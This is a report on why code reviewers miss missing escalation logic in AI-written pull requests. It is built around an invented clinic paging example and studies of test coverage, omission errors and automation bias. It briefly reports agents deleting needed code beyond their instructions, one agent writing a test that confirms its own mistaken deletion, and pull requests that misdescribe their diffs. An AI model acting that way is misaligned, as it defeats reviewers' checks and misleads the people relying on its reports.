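# Why code review misses absent escalation logic in AI-generated pull requests

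## What an escalation path is and how one goes missing from a pull request

Code review is a routine step in software development in which someone other than the author reads a change to a program and decides whether to accept it before it takes effect. The author may now be an AI coding agent, a system that writes code from a request in ordinary language. Reviewers look for mistakes in the lines they are shown. Missing logic is harder to catch, because every one of those lines can be correct while the code still lacks something the program needed to do.

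An escalation path is code that passes an urgent, failed or unanswered case to a person, or to a more senior person, usually within a time limit. For example, a monitoring program might phone an engineer when a server stops, then phone her manager if she doesn't answer. In this report, an "omission" is the absence of such behaviour from code that needs it, not a person's failure to act. There are few direct measurements of missing escalation paths. Most of the evidence is about related defects, such as missing input checks, and applies imperfectly to escalation paths.

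### Pull requests, diffs and tests

A team keeps the agreed version of a program's text files in a shared store called the codebase. To change the codebase, someone submits a pull request, which is a proposed change with a title and a short description. A reviewer reads it, comments, and either asks for more work or approves it. After approval, the team merges the change into the codebase. *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents wrote on the code-hosting site GitHub, includes a typical exchange in which GitHub Copilot submitted a change, a human reviewer commented on it, and Copilot made a further edit in reply.

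The reviewer mostly reads a diff, which shows added lines with a plus sign, removed lines with a minus sign, and a few unchanged lines around them for context. The reviewer doesn't see the rest of the codebase without opening it.

Most teams also keep tests, which are small programs that run the main program on a chosen input and check whether the result is what the test's author expected. Many teams automatically run all the tests on every pull request, so the reviewer sees beside the diff whether they passed.

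### The clinic example

An invented case will serve throughout. A clinic receives messages from patients through its website, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, labels each one urgent or routine. The clinic's software must page the on-call nurse about an urgent message. If nobody acknowledges the page within ten minutes, it must page the supervising doctor. And if the classifier fails, perhaps because the computer it runs on is down, the software must treat the message as urgent. In pseudocode, which imitates a program in plain words, the complete behaviour takes ten lines:

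```
when a message arrives:
    label = classify(message)
    if classify failed:
        label = "urgent"
    put message in the queue for label
    if label is "urgent":
        page the on-call nurse
        wait up to 10 minutes for an acknowledgement
        if nobody acknowledged:
            page the supervising doctor
```

An AI assistant submits a pull request that contains five:

```
when a message arrives:
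    label = classify(message)
    put message in the queue for label
    if label is "urgent":
        page the on-call nurse
```

The change classifies, queues and pages correctly. But if the nurse has left her pager on a desk, an urgent message waits until somebody happens to open the queue. If the classifier is down, the program stops at the line that calls it, and the message reaches neither a queue nor a pager.

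The same five lines can come about in two ways, and the difference matters for review. In version A the clinic already had the ten-line program, and the assistant rewrote it, say to move the clinic to a new paging service. The old rules then appear in the diff as removed lines:

```
      label = classify(message)
-     if classify failed:
-         label = "urgent"
      put message in the queue for label
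      if label is "urgent":
          page the on-call nurse
-         wait up to 10 minutes for an acknowledgement
-         if nobody acknowledged:
-             page the supervising doctor
```

The deleted lines are easier to notice in this diff than in most. A real rewrite would also replace the surrounding lines, so the five that matter would be among dozens of others marked with a minus sign. In version B, the message service is new, so every line of the diff has a plus sign, and neither the diff nor the codebase's history has a line that pages a doctor.

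Agents do make deletions like the one in version A, at least when their instructions contradict the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that gave two agents such instructions. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the instruction file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. When the experimenters restored the projects' original tests, those tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, and one added sentence of instruction stopped Codex CLI from doing so. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the agent and its instructions.

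A reviewer also can't rely on the pull request's description to mention the deletion. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) studied agents' refactorings, which are changes that should reorganise code without altering its behaviour. It found that 36.6% of them were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring, which makes it harder to verify that the old behaviour survived. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Gong and colleagues that agents' pull requests occasionally misdescribe the diff.

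The nearest evidence for version B comes from *RealBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models generate whole codebases. The generated code often lacked parts that the business logic needed, with core modules unfinished or filled with placeholders that did nothing. A reviewer can at least see a placeholder, but the clinic change contains no such clue.

### Why passing tests are no evidence about an untested case

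Suppose the clinic's pull request comes with three passing tests. They check that a message about chest pain goes to the urgent queue, that an urgent message pages the nurse, and that a request for a repeat prescription goes to the routine queue and pages nobody. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, and none of these involves a nurse who fails to answer or a classifier that is down. They would pass whether or not the code handled those cases.

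Test coverage, the share of executable changed lines that run during the tests, does not reveal the missing escalation path. The three tests run all five lines of the assistant's change, so coverage is 100%. If the same tests are applied to the complete ten-line program, with a stand-in nurse who acknowledges every page, coverage is 80%, because the tests never run the line that sets the label after a failure or the line that pages the doctor. Leaving out the escalation path raises coverage because only lines that exist are counted.

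Tests often miss even the code that agents do write. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. Of those that changed the program itself, 50.4% changed no tests. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. Lines that handle errors were tested least. Tests missed 86% of the lines inside the standard error-handling construct in Java and 81% in Python, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. Dipongkor and colleagues warn teams not to treat a passing test run as proof that any test covered the change.

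A case in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) shows how long such a gap can stay hidden. An agent had to make a schedule-reading program work under a newer version of Python. Its change passed the tests for that task and the next one, as did the human developers' change. Later the agent had to extend the program to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. It succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own earlier code, 8 of 10 tests failed because that code still used undefined names.

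In version A of the clinic example, unlike version B, the old program may have a test for the page to the doctor. That test would fail after the rewrite and alert somebody to the missing page. This protection lasts only as long as the test does, and an agent that rewrites code can rewrite its tests too. In *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark on removing obsolete code, the model Kimi deleted an interface that the program still required, then wrote a test to check that the interface was gone. That test passed, but an older test file, which the benchmark's designers used for validation, failed and exposed the mistake. In the clinic example, the equivalent would be a new test confirming that the program never pages the doctor.

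### Error handling and escalation

Reviewers do check what happens when an operation fails, and most programs contain code for it. In many programming languages, a failed operation raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the normal run of the program. The programmer can put risky lines in a try-catch block. If one of them raises an exception, the program jumps to a second set of lines, the handler. The design of *CatchAll* (2026), a tool that writes these blocks automatically, reflects how standard they are. They made up over 85% of the explicit exception-handling code in 3,200 Android projects. A handler may respond to one named kind of failure or, if it is a catch-all, to every kind.

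Imagine that the clinic's reviewer asks what happens when the classifier is down, and the assistant wraps its code in a try-catch block with this handler:

```
    on any error:
        write "could not process message" to the log
        continue with the next message
```

The answer looks responsible because the program no longer stops and the failure is recorded. But the log may not be read until tomorrow, if ever, and the patient's message has still reached nobody. Generic error handling determines what the program does next, while escalation requires that a named person, here the nurse or the doctor, learns of the case in time to act. A reviewer who checks whether the code handles errors will find that it does and may not look for the missing escalation.

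The handler has made matters worse in one respect, because without it a classifier failure would have stopped the program, which people tend to notice. With it, the program keeps running and looks healthy while urgent messages are lost. If the paging service refuses a page, that failure goes into the same log. No exception handler can deal with a nurse who doesn't answer, because her silence raises no exception. The page was sent without error, so only a timer that somebody deliberately added would detect the missing answer.

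Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, gives a starker example, a function that tries to save data, logs a warning if the save fails, and reports "ok" either way. He built a scanner for code that conceals failures and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 human-written files matched for language and size. It flagged 263 exception-handling failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The comparison deserves caution because Parris is the sole author, is testing his own tool, and concedes that some flagged patterns are intentional.

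A pull request can add a lot of error handling and still lack an escalation path. In an article for the software company LogRocket, a developer describes improving the error handling of a small file-reading function twice, once by hand and once with Claude Code. His own version added 10 lines, which logged each problem and moved on to the next file. Claude Code added 272 lines, covering failures he had not considered, and he asked whether all of it was necessary rather than what it lacked. This is one person's experience with one function, and skipping an unreadable file may be acceptable. Skipping an unreadable patient message is not, but the error handler would look the same in both cases.

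### What studies find missing from generated code

Two studies bear most closely on how often generated code lacks something it needs. Neither measures escalation paths.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, compared generated code with code that people had written for the same purpose. They took 230 Java tasks from real open-source projects and gave them to four small open models: DeepSeekCoder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 and 7 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and a rough gauge of its size. For each result that compiled, meaning that the computer could translate it into a working program, they counted the elementary yes-or-no conditions, such as "is this list empty?", and computed an index against the human version:

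index = (conditions shared with the human version + extra conditions) ÷ (conditions in the human version) − 1

A negative value means the generated code is less robust. On average, 43.1% of the compilable code scored below zero, 42.9% scored exactly zero, and 14.1% scored above zero. The human versions contained about two conditions each, while the generated versions contained between 1.4 and 1.8.

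For the clinic change, the same formula gives an index of 1 ÷ 3 − 1, or about −0.67, because the complete program has three conditions (did the classifier fail, is the label urgent, did nobody acknowledge) and the assistant's change has only one of them. The measure would therefore flag the change. But the formula counts every condition equally, regardless of its importance. If the assistant had also checked that the message was not blank and that the patient had a record number, the index would rise to zero, the same as for the human version, even though the change still wouldn't page the doctor.

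Li and colleagues then read 400 of the weaker results by hand and sorted the faults into "Error", where a check is present but has the wrong condition, and "Missing", where a needed check is absent. The second group has seven kinds, which are missing checks for null (an empty reference where the program expects data), specific values, ranges, true-or-false settings and data types, missing assertions, and missing error handling. The first four kinds made up around 90% of all the faults. Missing error handling was rare, partly because these tasks seldom called for it; only about 3% of the human versions contained a try-catch block.

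The study supports the general claim that generated code tends to lack checks, but it is much weaker evidence about the clinic. A programmer can tell from a function alone that an empty list would crash it, but not that a doctor should hear about an unanswered page after ten minutes. In 69% of the places where a condition was missing, "if" was among the models' three most likely continuations, which suggests that they came close to writing the check but not that they could have worked out whom to page.

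In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied a far larger set of 86,726 generated code samples that had failed. The samples came from seven models (Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 14B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-oss 120B) attempting 1,651 contest-style programming problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. A language model sorted the failures by cause, and its labels exactly matched human labels in 81% to 91% of a hand-checked sample, depending on the programming language and the type of error.

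Researchers found that generated code often lacks basic checks on its input and on the limits of its data. In C++, the most common crash came from reading past the end of a list or before its start, which accounted for 60% of runtime errors. In one Java example, the program looks up the entry two places before the current one without first checking that two earlier entries exist. A single condition would often fix these omissions.

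However, Nogueira and colleagues included only code that failed to compile or crashed while running, and excluded programs that ran but produced a wrong result. Their study would therefore have left out anything like the clinic change, because with a working classifier the assistant's five lines compile, run and page the nurse.

The choice of models also limits both studies. The robustness study used models from 2024 with at most 7 billion parameters, and Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that their seven models do not include the most recent systems. Within each study, the stronger models did better. The share of less robust code fell from 45.8% with the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder to 33.9% with the larger, and GPT-oss 120B produced 102 C++ compilation errors, compared with 2,486 for Qwen2.5 14B. It would be a mistake to apply the percentages to the assistants that teams use now. The difference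 between a check that follows from the code and a rule that follows from how a clinic works may persist, but neither study tested for that.

### Omitted logic before AI

Programmers left out necessary code long before AI wrote any. In *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) studied what he called persistent errors, those that eluded early detection and surfaced only once the software was in operation. Glass, who worked at Boeing Aerospace, took the 100 most recent error reports from each of two military aircraft systems, one with about half a million instructions and the other with about 100,000. He read the handwritten reports and derived his error categories from them.

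Omitted logic was the largest category, with 60 of the 200 errors. Glass defined it as "Code is lacking which should be present." Typical errors were conditions that left out a circumstance the program should have taken into account. The next largest category, failure to reset data, had 23 errors, and Glass noted that it was almost always a special case of omitted logic. He kept a separate category for inadequate requirements, with 11 errors, which suggests that he did not trace most omitted-logic errors to a bad specification. However, one person did all the sorting, and an error could fall under several categories.

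His sample contains only errors that had slipped past the checks of their day, so it can't show how often programmers leave code out. It does show that omissions are prominent among the faults that get through, which is more useful for understanding review. Glass later attributed roughly 35% of all software defects to missing logic paths, in a passage Cook quotes in a blog post on sins of omission in programming. Glass's 1981 remedies were careful peer review, desk checking (reading through one's own code by hand) and rigorous testing. He thought they could work but admitted that the concentration they demand is hard to achieve on complex software.

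### Four explanations for the approval

A reviewer might approve the clinic change for one or more of four reasons. Missing logic is hard to notice because reviewers tend to look at the lines a diff contains. Reviewers may also trust the assistant too much and treat its output, or the fact that it raised no concern, as a substitute for their own checking, a tendency known as automation bias. There may be too much generated code for anyone to read carefully enough to find an omission. Finally, the rule about the doctor may never have been written down, so the reviewer has nothing to compare the code with. In that case, hazard analysis may help, because it works back from possible harms to what the software must do.

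## The view that reviewers cannot easily see code that is not there

One explanation for the approval is that reviewers can see wrong code more easily than missing code. If the clinic change paged the nurse about routine messages instead of urgent ones, a careful reviewer could find the mistake by reading the code. But no line shows that the code fails to page the doctor. The reviewer has to think of that step unprompted and then confirm that it is missing. If this is the main difficulty, it should be about as great whether an AI assistant, a colleague or the reviewer herself wrote the change.

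### Thinking of the missing behaviour and then looking for it

In version B, the message service is new. The reviewer reads "page the on-call nurse" and agrees that the program should do that. To think of the supervising doctor, she has to ask what happens if the nurse doesn't answer, and nothing in the line prompts her to ask that. She could equally ask what happens if the queue is full, if the patient writes in Spanish, if the nurse's shift ends a minute after the page goes out, or if the same patient sends three messages in a row. Most of these questions won't matter for this change, but the list has no natural end, and she gets no signal if she stops before reaching the one that does.

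Even if the reviewer thinks of the unanswered page, she can't tell from the diff whether code exists to handle it. The clinic's paging service may already repeat unanswered pages and call the doctor, in which case the five lines are fine. Mazor states the general principle in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model* that to represent something as absent, people must know that they would know if it were present. The reviewer would know if the code were in the diff, because she has read it, but it could be elsewhere in the codebase without her knowing. She therefore has to open other files or ask the author, which she wouldn't need to do to catch a misspelt label.

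Version A is easier for the reviewer. The removed lines show the old rules, so she doesn't have to think of a ten-minute wait or a supervising doctor herself. She only has to check whether each removed rule reappears among the added lines. That is tedious in a long rewrite, and she may skip it, but the removed lines give her a finite list to work from.

A reviewer's expectations also determine how much a gap should worry her. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* analyses such inferences with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and predicts that the less probable an absence is, the more salient it will be. Suppose that every incomplete paging change at the clinic lacks a timer, and that one complete change in ten also lacks one because other code does the waiting. A missing timer is then ten times as likely in an incomplete change as in a complete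 one (1 ÷ 0.1), which is strong evidence that something is wrong. If the team usually keeps its timers in the paging service, so that nine complete changes in ten lack one, the ratio falls to about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9), and a missing timer is almost no evidence of a problem. A reviewer who has never thought about timers has no such ratio in mind, so the gap doesn't strike her as odd.

### The feature-positive effect

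People and animals learn more easily from something present than from something absent, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Jenkins and Sainsbury first described it in pigeons in 1969. Their birds learned faster when a mark meant that pecking would bring food than when food came only if the mark was missing.

*Concepts* describes a classroom exercise in which students see two numbers at a time, such as 147 and 239, then 724 and 639, then 947 and 865. They pick one of each pair and immediately learn whether they were right. When the correct number is the one that contains a 4, the vast majority work out the rule within ten pairs. When the pairs are the same but the correct number is the one without a 4, students almost certainly won't work out the rule within twenty.

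Newman, Wolff and Hearst established the feature-positive effect in humans in 1980. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes a typical experiment of theirs. Participants saw cards with four symbols each, guessed whether each card was "good", and heard after every guess whether they were right. One group, for whom a card was good if it had a triangle, needed 17.8 cards on average to discover the rule. The other group, for whom a card was good if it had no triangle, needed 62.9, about three and a half times as many.

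There are several explanations for the effect. One is that a present symbol is an obvious candidate for the rule, while the symbols missing from a card are unlimited. Another is that participants only have to recognize a present symbol, but must recall what other cards had to notice a missing one. Both fit the clinic reviewer, who sees "page the on-call nurse" and has to recall from another system or a past incident what usually follows it. Rassin cautions that nobody has tested these explanations, so the effect is better established than its cause.

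Something similar happens in visual search. People asked to find a circle with a line through it among plain circles take the same time however many plain circles there are, because the target stands out. When the target is instead the one plain circle among circles with lines, the search takes longer with each added circle, because people have to inspect the circles one by one.

The effect persists even when people are shown what is missing. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013), in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, gave 126 students problems about two decks of cards. A table showed how many of the 100 cards in each deck bore each letter. The students then saw one card, with its present and missing letters listed, and had to say which deck it probably came from. The present letters always pointed to one deck and the missing letters to the other.

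A simplified problem with two letters shows why this is a fair test. Suppose two decks have 100 cards each. 80 cards in deck 1 and 60 in deck 2 have a B, while 90 cards in deck 1 and 50 in deck 2 have a C. The drawn card has a B and no C. The B favours deck 1 by 80 to 60, or 1.33 to 1, and the missing C favours deck 2 by 50 to 10, or 5 to 1. Since the letters occur independently, we can combine these ratios. Together they favour deck 2 by 5 ÷ 1.33, or 3.75 to 1, but someone who looks only at the B will choose deck 1.

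The students' answers depended mostly on the letters that were present, even for students whose table listed how many cards lacked each letter, which spared them the subtraction. The more they relied on the present letters alone, the more confident they were. This suggests that even after noticing that a diff has no timer, a code reviewer may still give that fact less weight than the five correct lines she can see.

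Cherubini and colleagues connect the effect with positive testing, the habit of checking an idea by looking for things that should be there if it is true. A reviewer who reads the description "classify messages and page the nurse about urgent ones" will probably look for lines that classify and lines that page. She finds both, but this check could not have exposed the omission, because the description doesn't mention the doctor either.

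The difficulty of noticing absences may be weaker in individuals than the card experiment suggests, because that experiment compared separate groups. Rassin gave 82 undergraduates ten puzzles each, five in which a symbol's presence predicted the answer and five in which its absence did. On average, they solved 2.93 of the presence puzzles and 2.52 of the absence puzzles. Only 40% of them showed the effect, and 20% did better on the absence puzzles. When 66 students took the test twice, five weeks apart, the correlation between their scores was only 0.34, so a team couldn't rely on the test to pick reviewers who would stay good at noticing absences.

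An earlier experiment by Richardson and Massel, which Rassin also recounts, is more relevant to code review. The same people needed 39 trials to learn a rule about a present letter and 59 to learn a rule about a different, missing letter. The difference disappeared when they first learned that a letter's presence mattered and then learned a rule about the same letter's absence. By then they knew which letter to watch, much like the reviewer in version A, who can read the old rule about the doctor before she looks for it in the new code.

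All of these tasks are far from code review. They involve letters, triangles and cards, and the students who took part lacked the years of relevant knowledge that a reviewer brings to a diff. The tasks show that people find it hard to use the absence of something as information even in small, simple displays, which makes the view plausible. They can't show how often a professional reviewer would fail to notice that the code never escalates to a doctor.

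### Fault trees with branches removed

A closer parallel comes from engineering, where safety analysts use fault trees to judge how a complex system could go wrong. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure, such as a car that won't start, and divides the possible causes into branches and sub-branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) examined whether people would notice if the tree was incomplete.

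The full tree for the car had seven main branches: a weak battery, a faulty starting system, a faulty ignition system, a faulty fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree from which the experimenters had removed three of the specific branches. Removing the branches didn't make those faults less common, so participants who noticed the loss should have moved all the cars with those faults to "all other problems". That branch's share should have risen about sixfold, but it only roughly doubled. Experienced mechanics, who certainly knew that ignition systems fail, did little better than lay people.

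The mechanics' result matters most here because it shows that people can know something and still not think of it at the right moment. If anyone had asked them whether a bad ignition can stop a car, they would have said yes. But nothing in the diagram reminded them of the ignition, and what it did contain looked orderly and complete.

A tidy diff resembles the pruned tree. The assistant's five lines form a sensible whole, and each step follows from the last. They shape how the reviewer thinks about message routing, just as the tree shaped how the mechanics thought about cars. The diff is worse in one way, because it has no line like the tree's "all other problems" branch to remind people that the list might be incomplete.

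The comparison is imperfect because the mechanics were estimating proportions and nobody had told them to audit the diagram, whereas a reviewer is supposed to look for faults. Some mechanics may also have counted missing causes under a neighbouring branch, for instance by treating a dead starter as a battery problem, which would make them look more forgetful than they were. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by a pruned tree, though they still did not adjust completely. A reviewer who has built paging systems should therefore do better on the clinic change than one who hasn't, but could still miss the absent escalation logic.

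### Missing input checks in code review

The best direct evidence from code review is about a different omission, the missing input check. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked developers to review a change in which the program accepted data from users without checking that it was safe. The researchers wrote the change for the experiment, in Java, as part of a system for managing employees' holidays. It touched six methods and was about 140 lines long. Two senior developers checked that it had no faults apart from the planted ones.

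Each participant got one of two versions at random. In one, the program looked up an employee by inserting whatever the user typed as an ID directly into a database command. This allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a command in place of an ID and the database runs it. SQL injection is a standard textbook vulnerability, and a reviewer can recognise it from the code in the diff.

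The other version had a function that calculated what an employee owes for buying extra days of holiday. Braz and colleagues print the code, which amounts to this:

```
cost = days to buy × price multiplier for the employee's level × 10
```

The formula is right, but nothing stops the employee from entering a negative number of days. With −5 days and a multiplier of 2, the cost is −100, and the company pays the employee. The function needs a check that the number isn't below zero. Unlike the injection, this flaw has no famous pattern, and the code already in the function is correct.

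Participants reviewed the change in a web page that looked like Gerrit, a widely used review tool, and showed the old and new code side by side. Braz and colleagues told them only that the study was about improving code review. After the review, participants learned that the change contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and those who thought they had missed it could review the same code again. Both versions also contained an unrelated bug in the handling of an unusual case, included to check whether participants were making an effort.

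Of 472 people who opened the page, 146 produced valid results. They were mostly working developers, and 64% reviewed code daily.

| | Injection, with a visible cue (80 reviewers) | Missing check on negative numbers, with no visible cue (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 of the other 28 (46%) | 7 of the other 52 (13%) |
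| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |
| Found the unrelated bug | 39 (49%) | 37 (56%) |

Braz and colleagues summarise the first row by saying developers were seven times more likely to find the injection. That figure is a ratio of odds. The odds were 52 finders to 28 non-finders (1.86) in one case and 14 to 52 (0.27) in the other, which gives a ratio of 6.9. In percentages, reviewers found the injection about three times as often.

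The last row of the table shows that reviewers whose code lacked the check were no lazier than the others. More than half of them found the unrelated bug, and the small difference between the groups could easily be chance. That bug also didn't measurably distract people from the vulnerability, since finding one had no significant relation to finding the other. These reviewers were reading the code and catching mistakes in it, but most of them didn't notice that the check was missing.

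The most telling result came after the warning, when people knew that the code they had just read had a security flaw. Of the 52 who had missed the missing check, 45 still did not find it, though some may not have looked again. Eight said they had mistaken the unrelated bug for the vulnerability. The view would predict this mistake, because someone searching for a fault has good reason to stop after finding a visible one.

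The experiment does not quite prove that absence is the problem. Both versions lack input validation, but only the injection version shows a well-known route of attack in the diff, so its fault is both more visible and far more famous. Participants who found the injection said that it was common and easy to notice (18 mentions), that they had met it before (13), or that they knew about it (9). The results could also mean that developers find what their training covered, and would notice a famous omission as readily as a famous mistake. Telling these explanations apart would take a third version, with a fault that is as obscure as the less famous one but consists of a wrong line.

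Some of the misses also seem to come more from what reviewers thought their task was than from what they could see. Many of those who found the injection on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security. One had been looking only for good programming practices. This may be why the warning helped nearly half of the people who had missed the injection to find it. It helped far fewer of those who had overlooked the missing check, so a change in how they understood the task can't be all they needed.

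The percentages are only a rough guide to the clinic's case, and they could be too low or too high. The holiday system was easier to review because the diff contained everything a reviewer needed. A reviewer who thinks of negative numbers can see that people shouldn't be able to buy minus five days of holiday. The clinic's five lines don't imply the rule about the doctor in the same way. On the other hand, the participants had nothing at stake, as Braz and colleagues acknowledge. People who review a system they run themselves may be more attentive, and a developer who has been woken by a failed page will probably ask what happens when a page fails.

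### Omissions under reading and under testing

An older experiment complicates this view, because participants who read code found omissions rather well. Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs. Basili and Selby classed each fault as an omission, where code was missing, or a commission, where the code present was wrong. The participants used three techniques. In code reading, they worked out what each part of the code did, combined these into an account of the whole program, and compared that account with the specification, which states what the program should do. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification and looked for wrong results. In structural testing, they chose inputs to run every statement in the program.

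Code readers and functional testers found more of the omissions than structural testers did. Structural testing, like the clinic's 100% coverage figure, is based only on code that exists. But reading did about as well as functional testing, and among the professionals it found more faults overall than either kind of testing.

This is good evidence against any strong claim that readers can't find missing code. It also suggests that they can find it when they check the program against a specification. Basili and Selby's readers had one, and their technique required them to compare the program with it. Somebody else had already done the hard part, which is stating what the program should do. If the clinic's reviewer had a page of requirements that included "if nobody acknowledges within ten minutes, page the supervising doctor", and went through it line by line, she would very likely find the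 omission. But she has only the short description and the diff.

The programs were also small and old, and the participants had been set the task of finding faults. A reviewer with many other pull requests waiting may not match their performance.

### What reviewers comment on

Other evidence comes from what reviewers write. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the defects found in nine industrial reviews and 23 student reviews. About 75% did not affect the program's visible behavior but made the code harder to maintain, through problems such as unclear names, poor structure and missing documentation. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, reported that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned long-term maintainability.

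The share of review comments that identify defects does not show what fraction of the defects reviewers find, so the title of the Microsoft paper claims more than that share can support. Suppose that reviewers write 100 comments and 15 of them identify real defects. The share is 15% regardless of how many defects the code had. If it had 16, the reviewers found 94% of them and also gave a lot of advice about names. If it had 150, they found 10%. A low share is therefore weak evidence that reviewers look at the surface of the code and miss what lies beyond it, although it fits that view, since a reviewer can comment on a badly chosen name without knowing anything about clinics.

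Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many defects the code originally contained. Braz and colleagues knew because they had planted the defects, so their experiment is better evidence of what reviewers miss than any count of comments. Comment counts do show where reviewers focus their effort. A team that wants to know whether its reviewers ever think about escalation could search its old comments for the question "what if nobody answers?" Finding none over several years of paging code would be cause for concern.

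### How well the view stands up

Reviewers do sometimes find missing code. In the holiday experiment, 14 people found the missing check on their first reading, without any hint that the study was about security. When asked how, participants who had caught it mostly credited a routine. One wrote, "I always consider function inputs and outputs, especially if user-provided." Asking the same question of every function gives the reviewer an expected behaviour to look for, even when the diff leaves it out. Human reviewers also raise completeness more often than AI reviewers do.

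Practice seems to matter more than seniority. In Braz and colleagues' statistical model, people who often reviewed code or who kept vulnerabilities in mind while coding were more likely to find the flaw in the first review. Years of professional experience made no significant difference.

Doctors also have to reason from symptoms that a patient doesn't have. Cherubini and colleagues describe a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead of how well physicians did this in a real clinic. It found no significant tendency to underrate absent symptoms, but the investigators were wary of this result because an absent symptom may often have accompanied a present one that actually influenced the physicians' judgment. Still, doctors learn to ask about particular symptoms whether or not the patient mentions them, so they can weigh a "no" like any other answer. The clinic reviewer has nothing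 comparable unless she brings her own list of questions.

If a routine makes the difference, then the difficulty lies mostly in the first step, thinking of the behaviour at all, and people can learn to do better. Rassin (2014), in *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, found that telling participants that the answer might be something absent reduced the effect. It is a separate question whether such an instruction, or a checklist like the one Braz and colleagues tried in 2022, helps reviewers find real omissions in code. The 13% in the holiday experiment is a reason not to expect much from vague prompts, because those reviewers knew that there was a flaw but had not been told that it might be a missing line.

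Unlike the other explanations, this view predicts that reviewers should still miss omissions when the change is short, when a person wrote it and when they read it carefully. The holiday experiment used a short change written by a person, and the unrelated bug suggests that reviewers read it fairly carefully. Glass's aircraft software also fits, since people wrote it and omitted logic was still the largest group among the errors that escaped. Neither case involved an AI assistant or a large volume of generated code, so omissions can get through without them, though both could make the problem worse.

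A sharper test, based on the clinic example, is to give some reviewers version A and others version B, at the same length, and measure the catch rate, the share of defective changes that a reviewer rejects. If reviewers miss the defect because they don't think of the doctor, those with version A should do clearly better, because the removed lines mention her. Half of each group would also be told that a colleague wrote the change, and the other half that an AI assistant did. On this view, the label should make no difference. If reviewers approve more defective changes when they believe the assistant wrote them, the difficulty of seeing missing code is not the only cause.

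## The view that reviewers trust the assistant's output too readily

Suppose the assistant has submitted forty pull requests to the clinic's codebase this year and none has caused trouble. The message-routing change has a clear description, tidy code and three passing tests. The reviewer reads it faster than she would read a new colleague's work, and approves it. On this view, she misses the absent escalation logic because the assistant seems competent, so she checks its work less. Unlike the difficulty of seeing missing code, over-trust depends on what she believes about the author.

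### Following wrong advice and missing an alarm that never came

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can persist even when other information contradicts the system. This bias can lead to two kinds of error.

One way reviewers can trust the assistant's output too readily is by following wrong advice. Suppose the pull request's description says that the paging service already calls the supervising doctor after ten minutes. It doesn't, and the reviewer could find that out by opening one file, but she believes the description and approves the change.

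The other is the missed-alert error, in which a person fails to act because the automated aid raised no alarm. Automation researchers call this an "omission error", but they mean that the person omitted an action, not that code is missing.

A missing escalation path invites the missed-alert error, in which a reviewer overlooks a problem because nothing flagged it. If the assistant's code doesn't account for an unanswered page, its description won't contain a false claim about one. The description may be entirely accurate, the tests may pass and the formatting may be clean, so the reviewer sees no sign of trouble. Even a reviewer who distrusted the assistant enough to verify all its claims would find them true and could still miss the omission.

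### The flight-simulation experiment

Much of this view rests on *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Each of 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the right button. Half the students also had the computer aid, which announced these events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong or miss events, and that the gauges and map were always right.

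Each student went through 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.85 (82%) | 83.03 (94%) |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 5.82 (97%) | 3.56 (59%) |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 (100%) | 2.08 (35%) |
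| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The 100% follows from the totals, and it is unsurprising because students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow. The second row shows the missed-alert error. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it, although both groups could see those events on their own instruments. (Skitka's text gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but her average implies 59%.)

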